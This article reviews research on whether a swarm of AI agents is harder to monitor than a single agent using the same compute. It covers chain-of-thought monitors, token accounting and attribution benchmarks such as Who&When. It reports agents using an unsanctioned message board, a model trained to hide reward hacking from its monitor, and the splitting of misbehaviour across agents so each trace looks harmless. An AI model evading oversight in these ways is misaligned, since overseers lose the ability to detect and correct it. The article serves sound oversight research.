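# Whether a multi-agent swarm is harder to monitor than a single AI agent with equal compute

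## What is being compared, and what does equal compute mean?

An AI agent is a language model that works on a task in steps. At each step it calls a tool, such as a search engine or a program that runs code, reads the result, and chooses what to do next. A swarm is many agents that run at once and exchange messages or share work, with or without a coordinator. Developers monitor both kinds of system by reading what the agents wrote, or having another model read it, to catch misbehavior such as cheating on a test or entering a computer without permission. It is an open question whether a swarm is harder to monitor this way than a single agent when both use the same total computing power.

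The question became pressing in 2026, when OpenAI published two accounts of its work with groups of agents. *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* described training in which models delegate work to other agents that communicate with one another. *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* reported that about 10,000 agents had worked simultaneously on one mathematics problem.

### Agents, swarms and the records they leave

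Suppose an accounting department wants to find double payments among 1,000 invoices. One agent can open every invoice, note its supplier, date and amount, and compare the notes at the end. Ten agents can take 100 invoices each and send their notes to one of the ten, which compares them all.

A trace is the full record of one agent's run. It contains the agent's reasoning, its tool calls and their results, and the messages it sent and received. The reasoning, called the chain of thought, is the text a model writes before it acts or answers. Developers measure the length of a trace in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A thousand tokens is roughly 750 English words. A monitor is a model or a person that reads traces and flags misbehaviour. In the invoice example, the monitor gets one long trace or ten shorter ones. With ten, it can score each trace on its own (per-agent monitoring)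 or read all of them together in time order (pooled monitoring).

*PACE* (Sajjadi Mohammadabadi, 2026), a method for comparing multi-agent systems with single agents, distinguishes a swarm from a collection of separate agents by what each model call reads. It defines a thread as a series of calls that each read only the original task and the thread's own earlier output. Ten threads whose answers go to a vote count as ten samples. They become a multi-agent system when at least one call reads another thread's output. *PACE* also distinguishes what a design permits from what happens in a run. The two can differ widely. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports that in July 2026 about 1,200 OpenAI agents in separate sandboxes (isolated virtual computers) used an unsanctioned message board.

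OpenAI intends most of its agents to stay isolated during training and evaluation, and turns on the multi-agent features for a fraction of the samples. The newsletter Understanding AI explains the background, based on interviews with Noam Brown, who works on multi-agent systems at OpenAI. Earlier reasoning models had learned to think alone, and messages from other agents disrupted their work. Newer models sometimes train alongside other agents, and they are given tools to message them and encouraged to reach objectives together.

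### What it means to catch misbehaviour

The detection rate is the share of real cases of misbehaviour that a monitor flags. The false-positive rate is the share of harmless records that it flags. Neither rate is enough to judge a monitor on its own, since a monitor that flags everything has a detection rate of 100%. *Chain-of-Thought Monitoring Can Be Unreliable in Implicit-Influence Settings* (2026) reports a less extreme case, from experiments that nudged models toward different behaviour, implicitly in some runs and explicitly in others. In one setting the explicit nudge raised the detection rate by 11 points, but a combined score that also penalises false alarms rose only from 0.486 to 0.496.

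Anyone comparing the two systems also has to state whether false-positive rates are per trace or per run, because a swarm produces many traces in one run. If a monitor has a false-positive rate of 1% per trace, a single agent sets off a false alarm in about one of every hundred harmless runs. A swarm of 1,000 agents sets off about ten false alarms in each harmless run, if the rate stays the same for its shorter traces.

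Attribution is the further task of finding which agent caused an outcome and at which step. If a false entry appears in the accounting ledger and one agent did all the work, an investigator only has to find the step. With ten agents, the one that made the entry may have acted on a message from another, so the investigator also has to trace any instruction behind it.

Monitorability is how well a monitor can tell from the record whether an agent misbehaved, so it depends on the monitor as well as the record. *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2026) defines a behaviour as monitorable for a given class of monitors when a monitor in that class detects it more accurately than a baseline does on held-out cases. In one of the paper's tests, a jury of three language models graded another model's search for security flaws.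 The jury had the code, the reasoning trace, the final answer and the correct answer, but its accuracy on 59 analyses was only 0.42. Always giving the most common grade would have scored 0.53. Two human annotators agreed with each other much better than the jury agreed with either of them, so the material probably contained enough information to grade the analyses and the jury failed to use it.

*Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory* (2026) draws a related formal distinction between an ideal monitor, which has perfect knowledge of the system, and a practical one, which works from approximations. Both use a model's chain of thought to detect some attribute of its output, such as whether code bypasses its tests. A swarm could therefore be harder to monitor in two ways. Its traces might contain less information about that attribute, which would limit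 even the ideal monitor, or they might contain the information in a form that practical monitors miss.

*A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) scores a single model's chain of thought on legibility (whether a human can follow it) and coverage (whether it contains all the reasoning the model needed for its output). In a swarm, the reasoning behind one agent's action may be in another agent's chain of thought, so each agent's chain of thought can have poor coverage even if all of them together have good coverage.

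How often a system misbehaves and how easily a monitor detects the misbehaviour are separate questions, and a swarm may differ from a single agent on either. Suppose that, on the same task, a single agent misbehaves in 2 of 100 runs and the monitor flags 1 of them, while a swarm misbehaves in 20 of 100 runs and the monitor flags 16. The swarm is easier to monitor, with a detection rate of 80% against 50%. But an operator may well prefer the single agent, because it leaves one case undetected and the swarm leaves four. An account of a swarm that did harm is therefore evidence about monitoring only if it also includes what a monitor read and what it missed.

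### Ways to hold compute equal

Compute is the computing work a system does, and it has no single scale. PACE lists six measures in a "resource vector" and never adds them together.

| Measure | What it counts | What can still differ when two systems match on it |
|---|---|---|
| Thinking tokens | Text inside reasoning blocks, over all model calls | Prompts, tool results, messages between agents |
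| Total tokens | All input and output text, with system prompts and repeated histories counted once | Price, elapsed time, number of agents |
| Money | The dollar price of the calls | Amount of text, because prices vary by model and by type of token |
| Elapsed time | Either the sum of all call times or the time from start to finish | Amount of text, because many agents can write at once |
| Independent samples | Separate attempts whose results the system combines | Length of each attempt |
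| Tool calls | Uses of outside programs such as compilers, test suites and search engines | Amount of reasoning between calls |

Sajjadi Mohammadabadi reports arithmetic operations, which engineers count as FLOPs (floating-point operations), separately from the six, as a proxy for compute. FLOPs come closest to the physical meaning of "compute", but they don't determine a monitor's workload, because a large model and a small one can write the same number of tokens with very different amounts of arithmetic.

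No two different designs can match on all six measures. PACE therefore requires researchers to declare which measures they will match before looking at any results. For each measure, they also state whether they held it equal, held it roughly equal, let it differ but recorded it, or left it out.

*Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (Tran and Kiela, 2026) compares systems matched on thinking tokens, defined as intermediate reasoning tokens, excluding prompts and final answers. Across three model families, a single agent did as well as or better than several agents on questions that require several steps of inference. Matching on thinking tokens is reasonable for a study of accuracy, but in a study of monitoring it would leave out much of what the monitor has to read, because the trace also contains prompts, tool results and incoming messages.

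Two systems can make the same number of calls but use different numbers of tokens. In PACE's experiment, five agents debated exam questions for three rounds. Their 15 calls used as many tokens as about 22 independent samples, because each agent also read what the others wrote.

Runs with the same total number of tokens can also differ widely in price. *Anthropic releases Claude Opus 5.5, beating Fable 5.1 on key agentic benchmarks* (Franzen, 2026) gives the prices for a recent model from the developer Anthropic as $20 per million tokens of output, $4 per million of input, and $0.20 per million of input that the provider has already processed and stored. At those rates, a run of ten million output tokens costs $200. A run with one million output tokens and nine million fresh input tokens costs $56, or $21.80 if the nine million come from storage.

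Elapsed time is the most misleading way to match compute. Understanding AI reports, citing the document that Anthropic published with the same model, that 100 agents far outperformed groups of 10 and 30 when every group had two hours, but that the smaller groups caught up when they had longer. In two hours, 100 agents put in 200 agent-hours. A group of 10 puts in only 20, and would need 20 hours to reach 200.

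OpenAI's run on the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about the equations of fluid motion, shows how much the measures can differ. The agents reached their solution about 88 hours after the first one started. If all 10,000 had worked for the whole period, that would be 880,000 agent-hours, which would take a single agent at the same speed about a hundred years. A single agent therefore can't match such a swarm on both total text and elapsed time. Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) says that OpenAI executives put the cost in the "millions of dollars". That is plausible, because the approximately 130 billion output tokens that OpenAI reports would cost $2.6 million at Anthropic's price, although OpenAI used an internal model with no public price.

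Of these measures, total tokens is the best for a study of monitoring, because the monitor has to read the text regardless of the resources used to produce it. PACE also requires a researcher who claims that a multi-agent system beats a baseline to give the baseline at least as much of the declared resource. Likewise, to show that a swarm is harder to monitor for some reason other than volume, a researcher should compare it with a single agent that wrote at least as much. If the swarm is still harder to monitor, extra text cannot be the reason, provided that extra text never makes monitoring easier.

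### Total text, number of agents and length of trace

Let T be the total text in all the traces of a run, N the number of agents, and L the average length of a trace. By the definition of an average,

T = N × L

When T is 10 million tokens, the same amount of text can be arranged in very different ways. The reading times are for a person who reads 250 words a minute.

| Agents (N) | Average trace in tokens (L) | Time to read one trace | Time to read them all |
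|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10,000,000 | 500 hours | 500 hours |
| 10 | 1,000,000 | 50 hours | 500 hours |
| 1,000 | 10,000 | 30 minutes | 500 hours |

The average doesn't show how much trace lengths vary. A thousand traces with an average of 10,000 tokens might be 999 traces of 5,000 tokens and one of about five million. T also counts each trace in full, so it counts a message from one agent to nine others ten times, once in the sender's trace and once in each recipient's.

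When total compute T is fixed, adding agents shortens each agent's trace, so an equal-compute comparison between one agent and a swarm changes both the number of agents and the trace length. If a monitor catches more misbehaviour in 1,000 short traces than in a single long one, the reason may be that there are more agents or that each trace is a thousandth as long. Holding trace length L fixed instead does not solve this problem, because T then grows with the number of agents N.

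Real swarms can have long traces. OpenAI's 130 billion output tokens, divided among 10,000 agents, come to about 13 million per agent, more than the single agent in the table wrote. The figure is rough, because OpenAI gives the number of agents only to an order of magnitude and several groups worked on the problem. Still, it suggests that developers who add agents often add text too, so N and T rise together. The agents also sent 2.7 million messages, about one per 48,000 output tokens.

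### Three explanations

A swarm might be harder to monitor simply because it produces more text. There is more to read, and more harmless oddities set off false alarms. A fixed monitor budget (the compute spent on monitoring, often given as a share of the compute being monitored) also has to cover more text. If volume is the only reason, 10 million tokens are equally hard to monitor whether one agent wrote them or a thousand did.

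The length of each trace may matter more. A monitor reading a very long trace can miss one bad step in the middle. If length does matter more, splitting the single agent's 10-million-token trace among several agents should make monitoring easier.

The difficulty may instead come from dividing the work among agents. Misbehaviour can be split into pieces that are each harmless in their own trace. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi, writing about how agents pool evidence, gives a mathematical example that also applies to monitors. If three fair coins are tossed, someone who sees only two of them still has a 50% chance of guessing whether the number of heads is odd, while someone who sees all three knows the answer. In such a case, a monitor that scores each trace separately would fail however short the traces were, while one that pools them might succeed. Division can also help the monitor, because cooperating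 agents have to write to one another and the monitor can read their messages.

Testing this last explanation takes some care because T and L together fix N, so researchers cannot vary the number of agents while holding total text and trace length constant. They can instead vary whether the agents share work, by comparing 1,000 traces from agents that cooperate with 1,000 traces of the same length from agents that never read each other's output. Shorter traces may also make a swarm easier to monitor by as much as scattered evidence makes it harder, in which case a plain comparison at equal compute would show no difference.

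## Do many agents produce more text than one agent for the same work?

Many agents usually produce more text than one agent doing the same work. Anthropic's *Building multi-agent systems*, a guide for software developers, reports 3 to 10 times as many tokens for equivalent tasks. The range comes from Anthropic's own testing, and the guide doesn't include the data. If the range is roughly right, an observer could easily mistake an effect of the extra text for an effect of the number of agents.

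### New text and copied text

Anthropic gives three causes: each agent needs its own copy of the context, the agents exchange messages to coordinate, and they summarise their results when they hand work over. In the accounting example, if the instructions on what counts as a double payment run to 5,000 tokens, ten agents would receive 50,000 tokens of instructions between them. They would also message each other about suppliers they have in common, and nine of them would send summaries of their results to the tenth. In one Anthropic experiment with a planner, an implementer, a tester and a reviewer, the agents spent more tokens on coordinating than on the work itself.

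Copied text adds little work for a monitor that pools the traces, because it can read the instructions once and skip the other nine copies after a simple program confirms they are identical. A monitor that scores each trace separately has to read every copy. Even a monitor that pools the traces has to read messages and summaries, which are new text, because an agent can put a harmful instruction in a message or leave something important out of a summary.

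The token counts on a provider's bill include both the tokens a model reads and the tokens it writes. A language model keeps no memory between calls, so the software around an agent sends the whole history again at every step. In a pilot for *Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Pay When Agents Serve Users?*, Yang and Shi (2026) found that a single agent read 57 tokens for every token it wrote, so they counted only what the models wrote, including reasoning, tool calls and messages between agents.

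The tasks were conversations with simulated customers of an airline, a shop and a telephone company. A team of three agents (one that spoke to the customer, one that used the database and one that advised on company policy) typically wrote 2.8 to 6.1 times as much as a single agent built from the same model. The count excludes copied context, so copying can't explain the difference. In five of the 13 combinations of model and company, the typical team used up its whole allowance and might have written more without a limit. But a design flaw may have raised the figures. The agent that planned the database changes couldn't see the definitions of the database tools, and only about a quarter of its orders went through exactly as written.

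A system billed for fewer tokens can still leave more text for a monitor to read. Anchan and Sen (2026), in *Attention Tax, Handoff Tax*, had agents keep a running balance through a ledger of up to 100 transactions. Either one agent did the whole ledger, or a chain of agents did five transactions each and passed on a note. With 100 transactions, the single agent processed 2.0 million tokens of input and the chain only 0.2 million, because the single agent reread its growing history before each transaction. A monitor would read that history only once. At about 400 tokens per transaction, it is 40,000 tokens long, or roughly 50,000 with the model's own output. The same arithmetic gives slightly more for the chain, roughly 57,000 tokens across its twenty traces, which repeat the instructions and the notes.

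The overhead also depends on the number of agents. *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) reports that, in application development, tokens per agent fell until there were about eight agents and then rose, so beyond that point the total grew faster than the number of agents.

### One agent against several with equal reasoning budgets

A swarm might make up for its overhead by reasoning better. *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* tests this on FRAMES and MuSiQue, two sets of questions whose answers depend on a chain of facts. The models were Qwen3-30B-A3B, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

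Tran and Kiela gave every system the same cap on thinking tokens and tested six caps from 100 to 10,000. The single agent could use all its tokens in one call, while the multi-agent designs divided them among their workers. In the sequential design, a planner splits the question into steps, each worker passes its result to the next, and a final agent gives the answer. In the subtask design, the workers solve separate parts at the same time. In the role design, each worker has a job, such as finding facts or looking for pitfalls. In the debate design, two agents criticise each other's answers, and in the ensemble design, a judge picks from several independent answers.

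| Design | Average score, cap of 100 | Cap of 1,000 | Cap of 10,000 | Thinking tokens used at the 10,000 cap (Qwen3 on FRAMES) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 0.290 | 0.418 | 0.426 | 1,307 |
| Sequential | 0.364 | 0.379 | 0.387 | 1,808 |
| Subtasks | 0.322 | 0.369 | 0.399 | 3,001 |
| Roles | 0.363 | 0.381 | 0.423 | 4,850 |
| Debate | 0.370 | 0.388 | 0.420 | 4,061 |
| Ensemble | 0.280 | 0.333 | 0.420 | 5,571 |

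With only 100 tokens, the models can hardly reason at all, and most of the multi-agent designs outperform the single agent. From 500 tokens upwards, the single agent has the highest average, though at 10,000 its lead over three of the designs is less than one percentage point. Exceptions include Gemini 2.5 Pro on MuSiQue, where debate scored 0.458 at the highest token cap and the single agent scored 0.428.

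Although the caps were equal, the ensemble in the Qwen3 runs on FRAMES used more than four times as many thinking tokens as the single agent and reached the same accuracy, 0.263. This strengthens the case for the single agent. It also means that a monitor would have had more than four times as much reasoning to read from the ensemble.

Systems that use the same number of tokens can show different amounts of reasoning. For Gemini 2.5 Flash on MuSiQue, Google's interface reported almost the same number of thinking tokens for the single agent (1,687) and the sequential multi-agent design (1,681). The visible reasoning, however, came to an estimated 359 tokens for the single agent and 977 for the sequential design, or 2.7 times as much. This gives a monitor more to read but may also give it more evidence.

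Tran and Kiela also offer a mathematical reason to expect a single agent to do at least as well. Let Y be the correct answer, C everything the single agent has in its context, and M the messages that agents pass on, which they write from C. The data processing inequality, a standard result in information theory, then gives

I(Y; C) ≥ I(Y; M)

where I measures how much one quantity reveals about another. Rewriting information can lose some of it but can't add any. An agent that has C could always write M itself and then answer as the receiving agent would, so its lowest possible error rate can't be higher. If an accounting agent leaves the invoice dates out of its notes, no amount of reasoning by the recipient will bring them back.

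The argument holds only if the single agent makes full use of its context, and real models don't. To test how much this matters, Tran and Kiela damaged Qwen3's reasoning text before the model answered. With 30% of the text replaced by random tokens, the single agent still scored higher than the sequential design, 0.243 to 0.217. With 70% replaced, the sequential design scored higher, 0.225 to 0.200.

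### When a fresh context is worth a handoff

Anchan and Sen use this weakness to model when several agents should do better than one. A long context makes each step more likely to fail, which they call the attention tax. A handoff can also cause failure, because a note can omit things the next agent needs, and they call this the handoff tax. They measure both as log-loss, which is −log(1 − ε) for a step that fails with probability ε, so that the losses of all the steps add up to the loss of the whole task.

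Their model has two crossover conditions. One concerns dividing a task into consecutive pieces, which pays once the attention tax that fresh agents avoid exceeds the cost of the handoffs. In the simplest case, each agent takes one step and the log-loss rises in a straight line with the length of the context. Dividing the task then wins when the number of steps d satisfies

d > 2(h + λs) / (λk)

where h is the handoff tax, λ is the extra loss per token of context, s is the length of a note and k is the number of tokens each step adds. With their illustrative values (h = 0.02, λ = 0.000005, s = 300, k = 400) the right-hand side is 21.5, so one agent should handle tasks of up to 21 steps. If a longer context does no harm, λ is zero and the single agent always does at least as well, in agreement with Tran and Kiela.

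The other condition concerns several agents that attempt the same step and vote, compared with one agent that thinks for as long as all of them combined. More votes remove independent mistakes but not those that most of the agents make together, and more thinking also leaves some errors. With enough agents, voting makes fewer errors if the shared failure rate is lower than the error rate that remains after unlimited thinking. For example, if each attempt fails 5.5% of the time and failures have a correlation of 0.12, the simplest version of the model gives a shared failure rate of 0.7%.

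The ledger experiment tested the condition for dividing a task, using gpt-oss-20b and 100 ledgers of each length. Some transactions cancelled or released earlier ones but identified them only by number, so the agent had to find the amount in its history or in a note. The single agent's failure rate per transaction rose from 2.7% when its context was under 2,000 tokens to 71% above 36,000. From this curve and a separate measurement of the handoff tax, Anchan and Sen predicted that the chain would outperform the single agent on ledgers of 10 or more transactions.

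| Transactions | Tokens written, single agent | Tokens written, chain | Correct final balance, single agent | Correct final balance, chain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 806 | 1,611 | 49% | 64% |
| 50 | 2,873 | 4,797 | 4% | 18% |
| 100 | 10,046 | 10,195 | 0% | 10% |

The chain won at all three lengths tested, but all three were above the predicted crossover, so the experiment didn't test whether the single agent wins on shorter ledgers. It also covered only one model and one task, and the agents in the chain worked one after another, unlike those in a swarm.

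The token columns matter more for monitoring. The chain wrote twice as much as the single agent on the shortest ledgers and about the same amount on the longest. The chain's notes added a steady overhead, while the single agent's reasoning grew from about 40 to about 100 tokens per transaction as its history got longer. A multiplier measured on short tasks may therefore overstate how much extra text a swarm produces on long ones.

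### Tasks that divide well and tasks that do not

*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025), the largest comparison so far, suggests that the task matters more than the number of agents. The researchers, from Google and MIT, tested single agents and four multi-agent designs in 260 combinations of model, design and task. They gave every system the same maximum total number of iterations, so each agent in a team had fewer than an agent working alone.

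On financial analysis, where agents can research different parts of a question separately, a team with a coordinator scored an average of 0.631, compared with 0.349 for a single agent, a relative gain of 81%. On planning tasks in the game Minecraft, where each step depends on the one before, every multi-agent design did worse than the single agent. Agents that worked independently did worst, scoring 0.170 against the single agent's 0.568. Results on the other four benchmarks ranged from a relative loss of 35% to a gain of 9%.

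The Minecraft traces show how a team can produce more text without doing more useful work. To make a wall, a single agent looked up the recipe, moved the materials and crafted the item. In a team, one agent researched the recipe, another checked an inventory that all of them could already see, and only the third did necessary work.

Even with matched iterations, the team with a coordinator took 27.7 turns and the single agent took 7.2, according to Yang and Shi. The study's systems had the same average reasoning budget, about 4,800 tokens per trial. The extra turns can mean more tool calls, results and messages for a monitor to check.

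Kim and colleagues derived a rule of thumb from their results that extra agents stop helping once a single agent succeeds about 45% of the time. Yang and Shi found no support for it in their customer conversations. Their team did worse than the single agent by a weighted average of 28 percentage points. In the three combinations where they removed the team's token limit, the team at best matched the single agent, and it used 5.5 times as many tokens as the single agent typically did. These results are weak evidence about better-designed teams because of the flaw in how this team planned its database changes.

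### A swarm that found more per token

Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes an experiment in which the advantage appeared to be reversed. Agents running Claude Mythos Preview searched open-source software for security vulnerabilities. In one arm, independent agents each examined an assigned section of code. In the other, 45 agents searched 15 software projects, shared a forum and reviewed each other's findings, and a separate agent decided which findings were valid and new.

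The independent agents found 21 vulnerabilities in 6.5 million tokens, or 3.2 per million. The swarm found 266 in 27 million, or 9.9 per million. If these figures are taken at face value, the swarm produced about a third as much text for each vulnerability it found.

But the two groups did different work. Anthropic had told the independent agents to look in the core directories of each project, while the swarm could search wherever it expected to find the most vulnerabilities. About half of the swarm's finds came from outside the core. Counting only its core finds, the swarm found roughly 4.9 vulnerabilities per million tokens, which understates its rate in the core because the token count includes its searches elsewhere. Anthropic considers the two methods comparable on the core code. The swarm's rate is still about one and a half times as high, but the independent agents made only 21 finds,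 so chance could account for much of the gap.

Most of the threefold advantage therefore came from a larger search area. Coordination may have helped the swarm choose where to look, since its agents built their own tools and specialised in particular kinds of vulnerability. To measure the effect of coordination, Anthropic would need a third arm of independent agents with the same freedom to search. The experiment also had no single-agent arm, so it can't show how much text one agent would have needed.

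### Equal tokens or equal work

When a swarm needs more tokens than one agent for the same job, a researcher can hold either the tokens or the work equal, but not both. Suppose one agent does a job in 1 million tokens and a swarm takes 3 million, the low end of Anthropic's range. If each does the job once, the monitor has to read three times as much text for the swarm. At a constant rate of false alarms per token, it also raises three times as many false alarms. This comparison is the right one for an operator choosing between the two systems, because an operator who uses the swarm has to monitor the extra text, but it can't separate the effect of having more agents from the effect of having more text.

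Comparing a swarm with a single agent at equal compute requires holding tokens equal, and raising the single agent's token cap is not enough. Tran and Kiela's Qwen3 agent used only 1,307 of its 10,000 available thinking tokens on FRAMES, and a prompt asking for more analysis raised this only to 1,327. Giving the agent three jobs in a row would work better. It would then have more chances to misbehave, so the detection rate would be a fairer measure than the number of missed cases. The trace would also be three times as long, which may itself change how much a monitor catches.

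Researchers comparing a swarm with a single agent should match the number of tokens in the traces rather than the number billed. They should also report how much text the agents' contexts share and how much work each system completed. In the Minecraft tests, independent agents scored less than a third as much as the single agent on a nominally equal budget. Agents that keep failing may misbehave differently from agents that succeed, and some of that misbehavior may be easier to detect.

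## Does a longer trace make misbehaviour harder to find?

A longer trace can make misbehaviour easier or harder to find. If an accounting agent writes out its reasons for every invoice, a monitor has more chances to notice that the agent stopped checking and started guessing. But the monitor has to pick that moment out of the reasoning about hundreds of other invoices, and remember what the agent wrote earlier to recognise a contradiction. Which effect is stronger depends on what the extra text contains and which monitor reads it.

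### What more reasoning can reveal

Reading a chain of thought helps a monitor only if it reveals something about the output that the prompt doesn't. *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory* measures this extra information as I(Z;O|X), where X is the prompt, Z the chain of thought and O the output. If I(Z;O|X) is zero, even an ideal monitor gains nothing by reading the chain of thought.

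Suppose the accounting agent invents its report in half of its runs and does the work properly in the rest. A monitor that sees only the prompt can only guess, and is right 50% of the time. If the chain of thought always reveals whether the report will be invented, I(Z;O|X) is one bit, the answer to one yes-or-no question, and an ideal monitor is always right. If the agent writes "I will check every invoice" in every run, I(Z;O|X) is zero, however many times it repeats the sentence. If the agent admits to inventing the report in half of the runs where it invents one, and never makes a false admission, I(Z;O|X) is about 0.31 bits and the best possible accuracy is 75%.

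A value above zero is necessary but not sufficient, because the chain of thought may reveal the wrong things about the output. Let Y be the attribute the monitor is looking for, here whether the agent invented the report. Then

I(Z;O|X) = I(Z;Y|X) + I(Z;O|X,Y)

The term I(Z;Y|X) measures how much the chain of thought reveals about the misbehaviour, and the last term measures everything else it reveals about the output. An agent that writes three pages about the layout of its report increases only the last term. The paper proves that a monitor's gain in accuracy over one that sees only the prompt is at most √(2 × I(Z;Y|X)), with information measured in nats (one bit is about 0.69 nats). The limit is loose. In the 0.31-bit example, it allows a gain of 66 percentage points, but the best monitor gains 25.

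Adding text to a trace can't hurt an ideal monitor, which can ignore whatever is irrelevant. A longer trace can therefore do harm only because practical monitors make errors, which the paper divides into two kinds. The information gap is the monitor's failure to work out from the reasoning what the agent will do, for example because it overlooks a sentence in a long trace. The elicitation error is its failure to recognise misbehaviour even when it knows what the agent did. According to the paper, elicitation error is likely to be the bigger problem with current models, which have little ability to hide their reasoning in coded text.

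A longer trace doesn't always give a monitor more evidence of misbehaviour. In one of the paper's experiments, the researchers trained a small Qwen model on hard mathematics problems with a scoring flaw that gave any negative number the same reward as the correct answer. They also rewarded the model when a monitor found nothing suspicious in its chain of thought. The model learned to write reasoning that looked genuine while still exploiting the flaw, so a monitor could read any amount of that reasoning without learning about the cheating.

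*A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, from Google DeepMind, addresses part of this problem. It uses a language model to score a chain of thought from 0 to 4 on legibility, which is how easily the user could follow it, and on coverage, which is how much of the necessary reasoning it contains. Deleting paragraphs from good chains of thought lowered coverage but often left legibility unchanged. On difficult exam questions they answered correctly, five models from 2025, including Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1, averaged at least 97% of the maximum score for legibility and at least 95% for coverage.

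Neither score penalises length, so a chain of thought can include several wrong approaches and still get full marks. If a model buried one incriminating line in harmless text, it would lose marks only if the text became hard to follow or the scoring model missed the line. High scores therefore suggest that the evidence is in the text, but they don't show that a monitor would find it in a long trace.

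In *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (2026), a benchmark of failed multi-agent runs, accuracy at finding the step that caused the failure dropped by 76% when information was missing from the traces, and accuracy at finding the responsible agent dropped by 22%. Shortening traces to make them easier to read may therefore make failures harder to diagnose overall.

### Searching for one mistake in a long log

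*Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) tested how well language models search through such records. Its dataset, Who&When, contains 184 logs of failed runs from 127 multi-agent systems that were trying to answer real-world questions with tools such as web browsers. Three experts spent a total of 84 hours labelling each log with the earliest mistake whose correction would have turned the failure into a success, and the agent that made it. They were unsure about 15% to 30% of their labels before they discussed them.

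The researchers then asked GPT-4o to find the same agent and step, using three methods. The table gives averages over two groups of systems, both when GPT-4o had the correct answer to the original question and when it did not.

| Method | How GPT-4o reads the log | Right agent | Right step |
|---|---|---|---|
| All at once | Reads the whole log, then answers | 53.5% | 8.7% |
| Step by step | Judges each step in order and stops at the first mistake | 32.1% | 14.2% |
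| Binary search | Chooses the half with the mistake, then repeats | 40.5% | 13.6% |
| Random guess | Doesn't read it | 20.6% | 11.6% |

The study's figures of 53.5% for finding the agent and 14.2% for finding the step come from different methods. Reading the whole log was best for finding the agent, probably because it let GPT-4o compare the agents' behaviour. But this method found the right step less often than random guessing would, and the step-by-step method beat guessing by less than three percentage points.

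Zhang, Yin and colleagues tested the effect of length using only the 58 logs from Magentic-One, a hand-built system of five agents. They sorted these into bands of 5–17, 19–29, 31–49, 51–91 and 93–130 steps. All three methods became less accurate at identifying both the agent and the step at fault as the logs got longer. In the longest band, GPT-4o found almost none of the right steps.

Step accuracy falls partly because longer logs have more steps to choose from. A random guess is right 10% of the time in a log of 10 steps and 1% in a log of 100. The fall in agent accuracy is better evidence of a real effect of length, because every log has the same five agents to choose from. But longer logs probably come from harder tasks, in which the agents make more mistakes, so length may not be the only cause.

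Finding the approximate location was much easier. Given the whole log at once, GPT-4o came within five steps of the right one in 43% of the Magentic-One logs, although in the shortest logs that range covers most of the record. GPT-4o also did better when it first named an agent from the whole log and then examined only that agent's steps. It found the right step in 12.3% of cases, compared with 7.9% for the step-by-step method alone, but used about 149,000 tokens instead of 88,000.

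These figures measure attribution, not detection. GPT-4o was told that every run had failed, so it did not have to decide whether anything was wrong, and the study has no false-positive rate. The failures were also ordinary mistakes. Misbehaviour might be harder to catch if the agent deliberately hides it, or easier if the agent openly breaks into a computer.

### Why the logs cannot separate length from number of agents

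Magentic-One always has five agents, so the length bands don't measure the effect of adding agents. The other 126 systems, which an algorithm generated, don't help much either. *POIROT* (2026), which used 121 of their logs, counts 23 with two agents, 89 with three and 9 with four. All of these logs have at most 10 steps.

GPT-4o found the right step less often in the Magentic-One logs than in the algorithm-generated ones. The Magentic-One logs have more agents and are usually much longer, and either difference could explain the result. Who&When contains no single-agent logs, so it can't show whether GPT-4o would do as badly on 100 steps by one agent.

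A successor, Who&When Pro, includes both single-agent and multi-agent runs. According to *ReCast* (2026), the dataset's creators inserted errors into successful runs and kept only those where the error caused a failure. This left 12,326 failed runs, and the creators know exactly where each failure began. The dataset could be used to compare one agent with several at the same trace length, but only for short traces, because the runs average 7.5 steps.

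### Better methods and newer models

Some methods use the extra evidence in longer logs. *Who is Introducing the Failure?* (Ge, Xie and colleagues, 2025) describes one called FAMAS, which reruns a failed task 20 times and looks for actions that keep appearing when the task fails and are less common when it succeeds. If failed runs usually include a particular web search and successful runs use a different one, the first search is a likely cause.

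FAMAS named the right agent in 57.6% of the Who&When logs and the right action in 29.3%. Unlike GPT-4o, it found the right action more often in the Magentic-One logs (41.4%) than in the shorter, algorithm-generated ones (23.8%). Among the Magentic-One logs, its accuracy was lowest in those with fewer than 12 steps, peaked in those with 12 to 37, and fell in longer ones, which had up to 65. Ge and colleagues attribute this to too little evidence in very short logs and too much noise in very long ones. Zhang, Yin and colleagues count up to 130 steps in logs from the same system, so the two studies apparently define a step differently, and their length bands don't match.

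The peak shows that a longer trace can help a monitor up to a point, but FAMAS has an advantage over a monitor that reads one trace because it also uses 20 more attempts at the same task. It takes an average of 105 minutes per log. An operator could use it to investigate a failed accounting run, but not a real break-in, because the operator could hardly let an agent repeat the break-in 20 times.

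Newer models have made attribution more accurate. Ge and colleagues report that the best of the three original methods, using GPT-4o, found the right step in 19.7% of all 184 Who&When logs, even with the correct answers available. *LongRCA Bench* (Zhang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) repeated the test with DeepSeek-V4-Flash, and those three methods and two more recent ones scored between 30.4% and 36.4%.

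Zhang, Feng and colleagues then ran the same five methods on their own 1,140 failed runs, which average 156 steps. Accuracy was only 2.8% to 13.2%. The tasks and the agents' ways of working also differed, so they don't attribute the whole gap to length. When they sorted their runs by length, every method did worse in each of the longer groups than in the shortest, but accuracy didn't fall steadily. The accuracy of their own method, RCTA, rose from 18.6% in the second-longest group to 23.6% in the longest.

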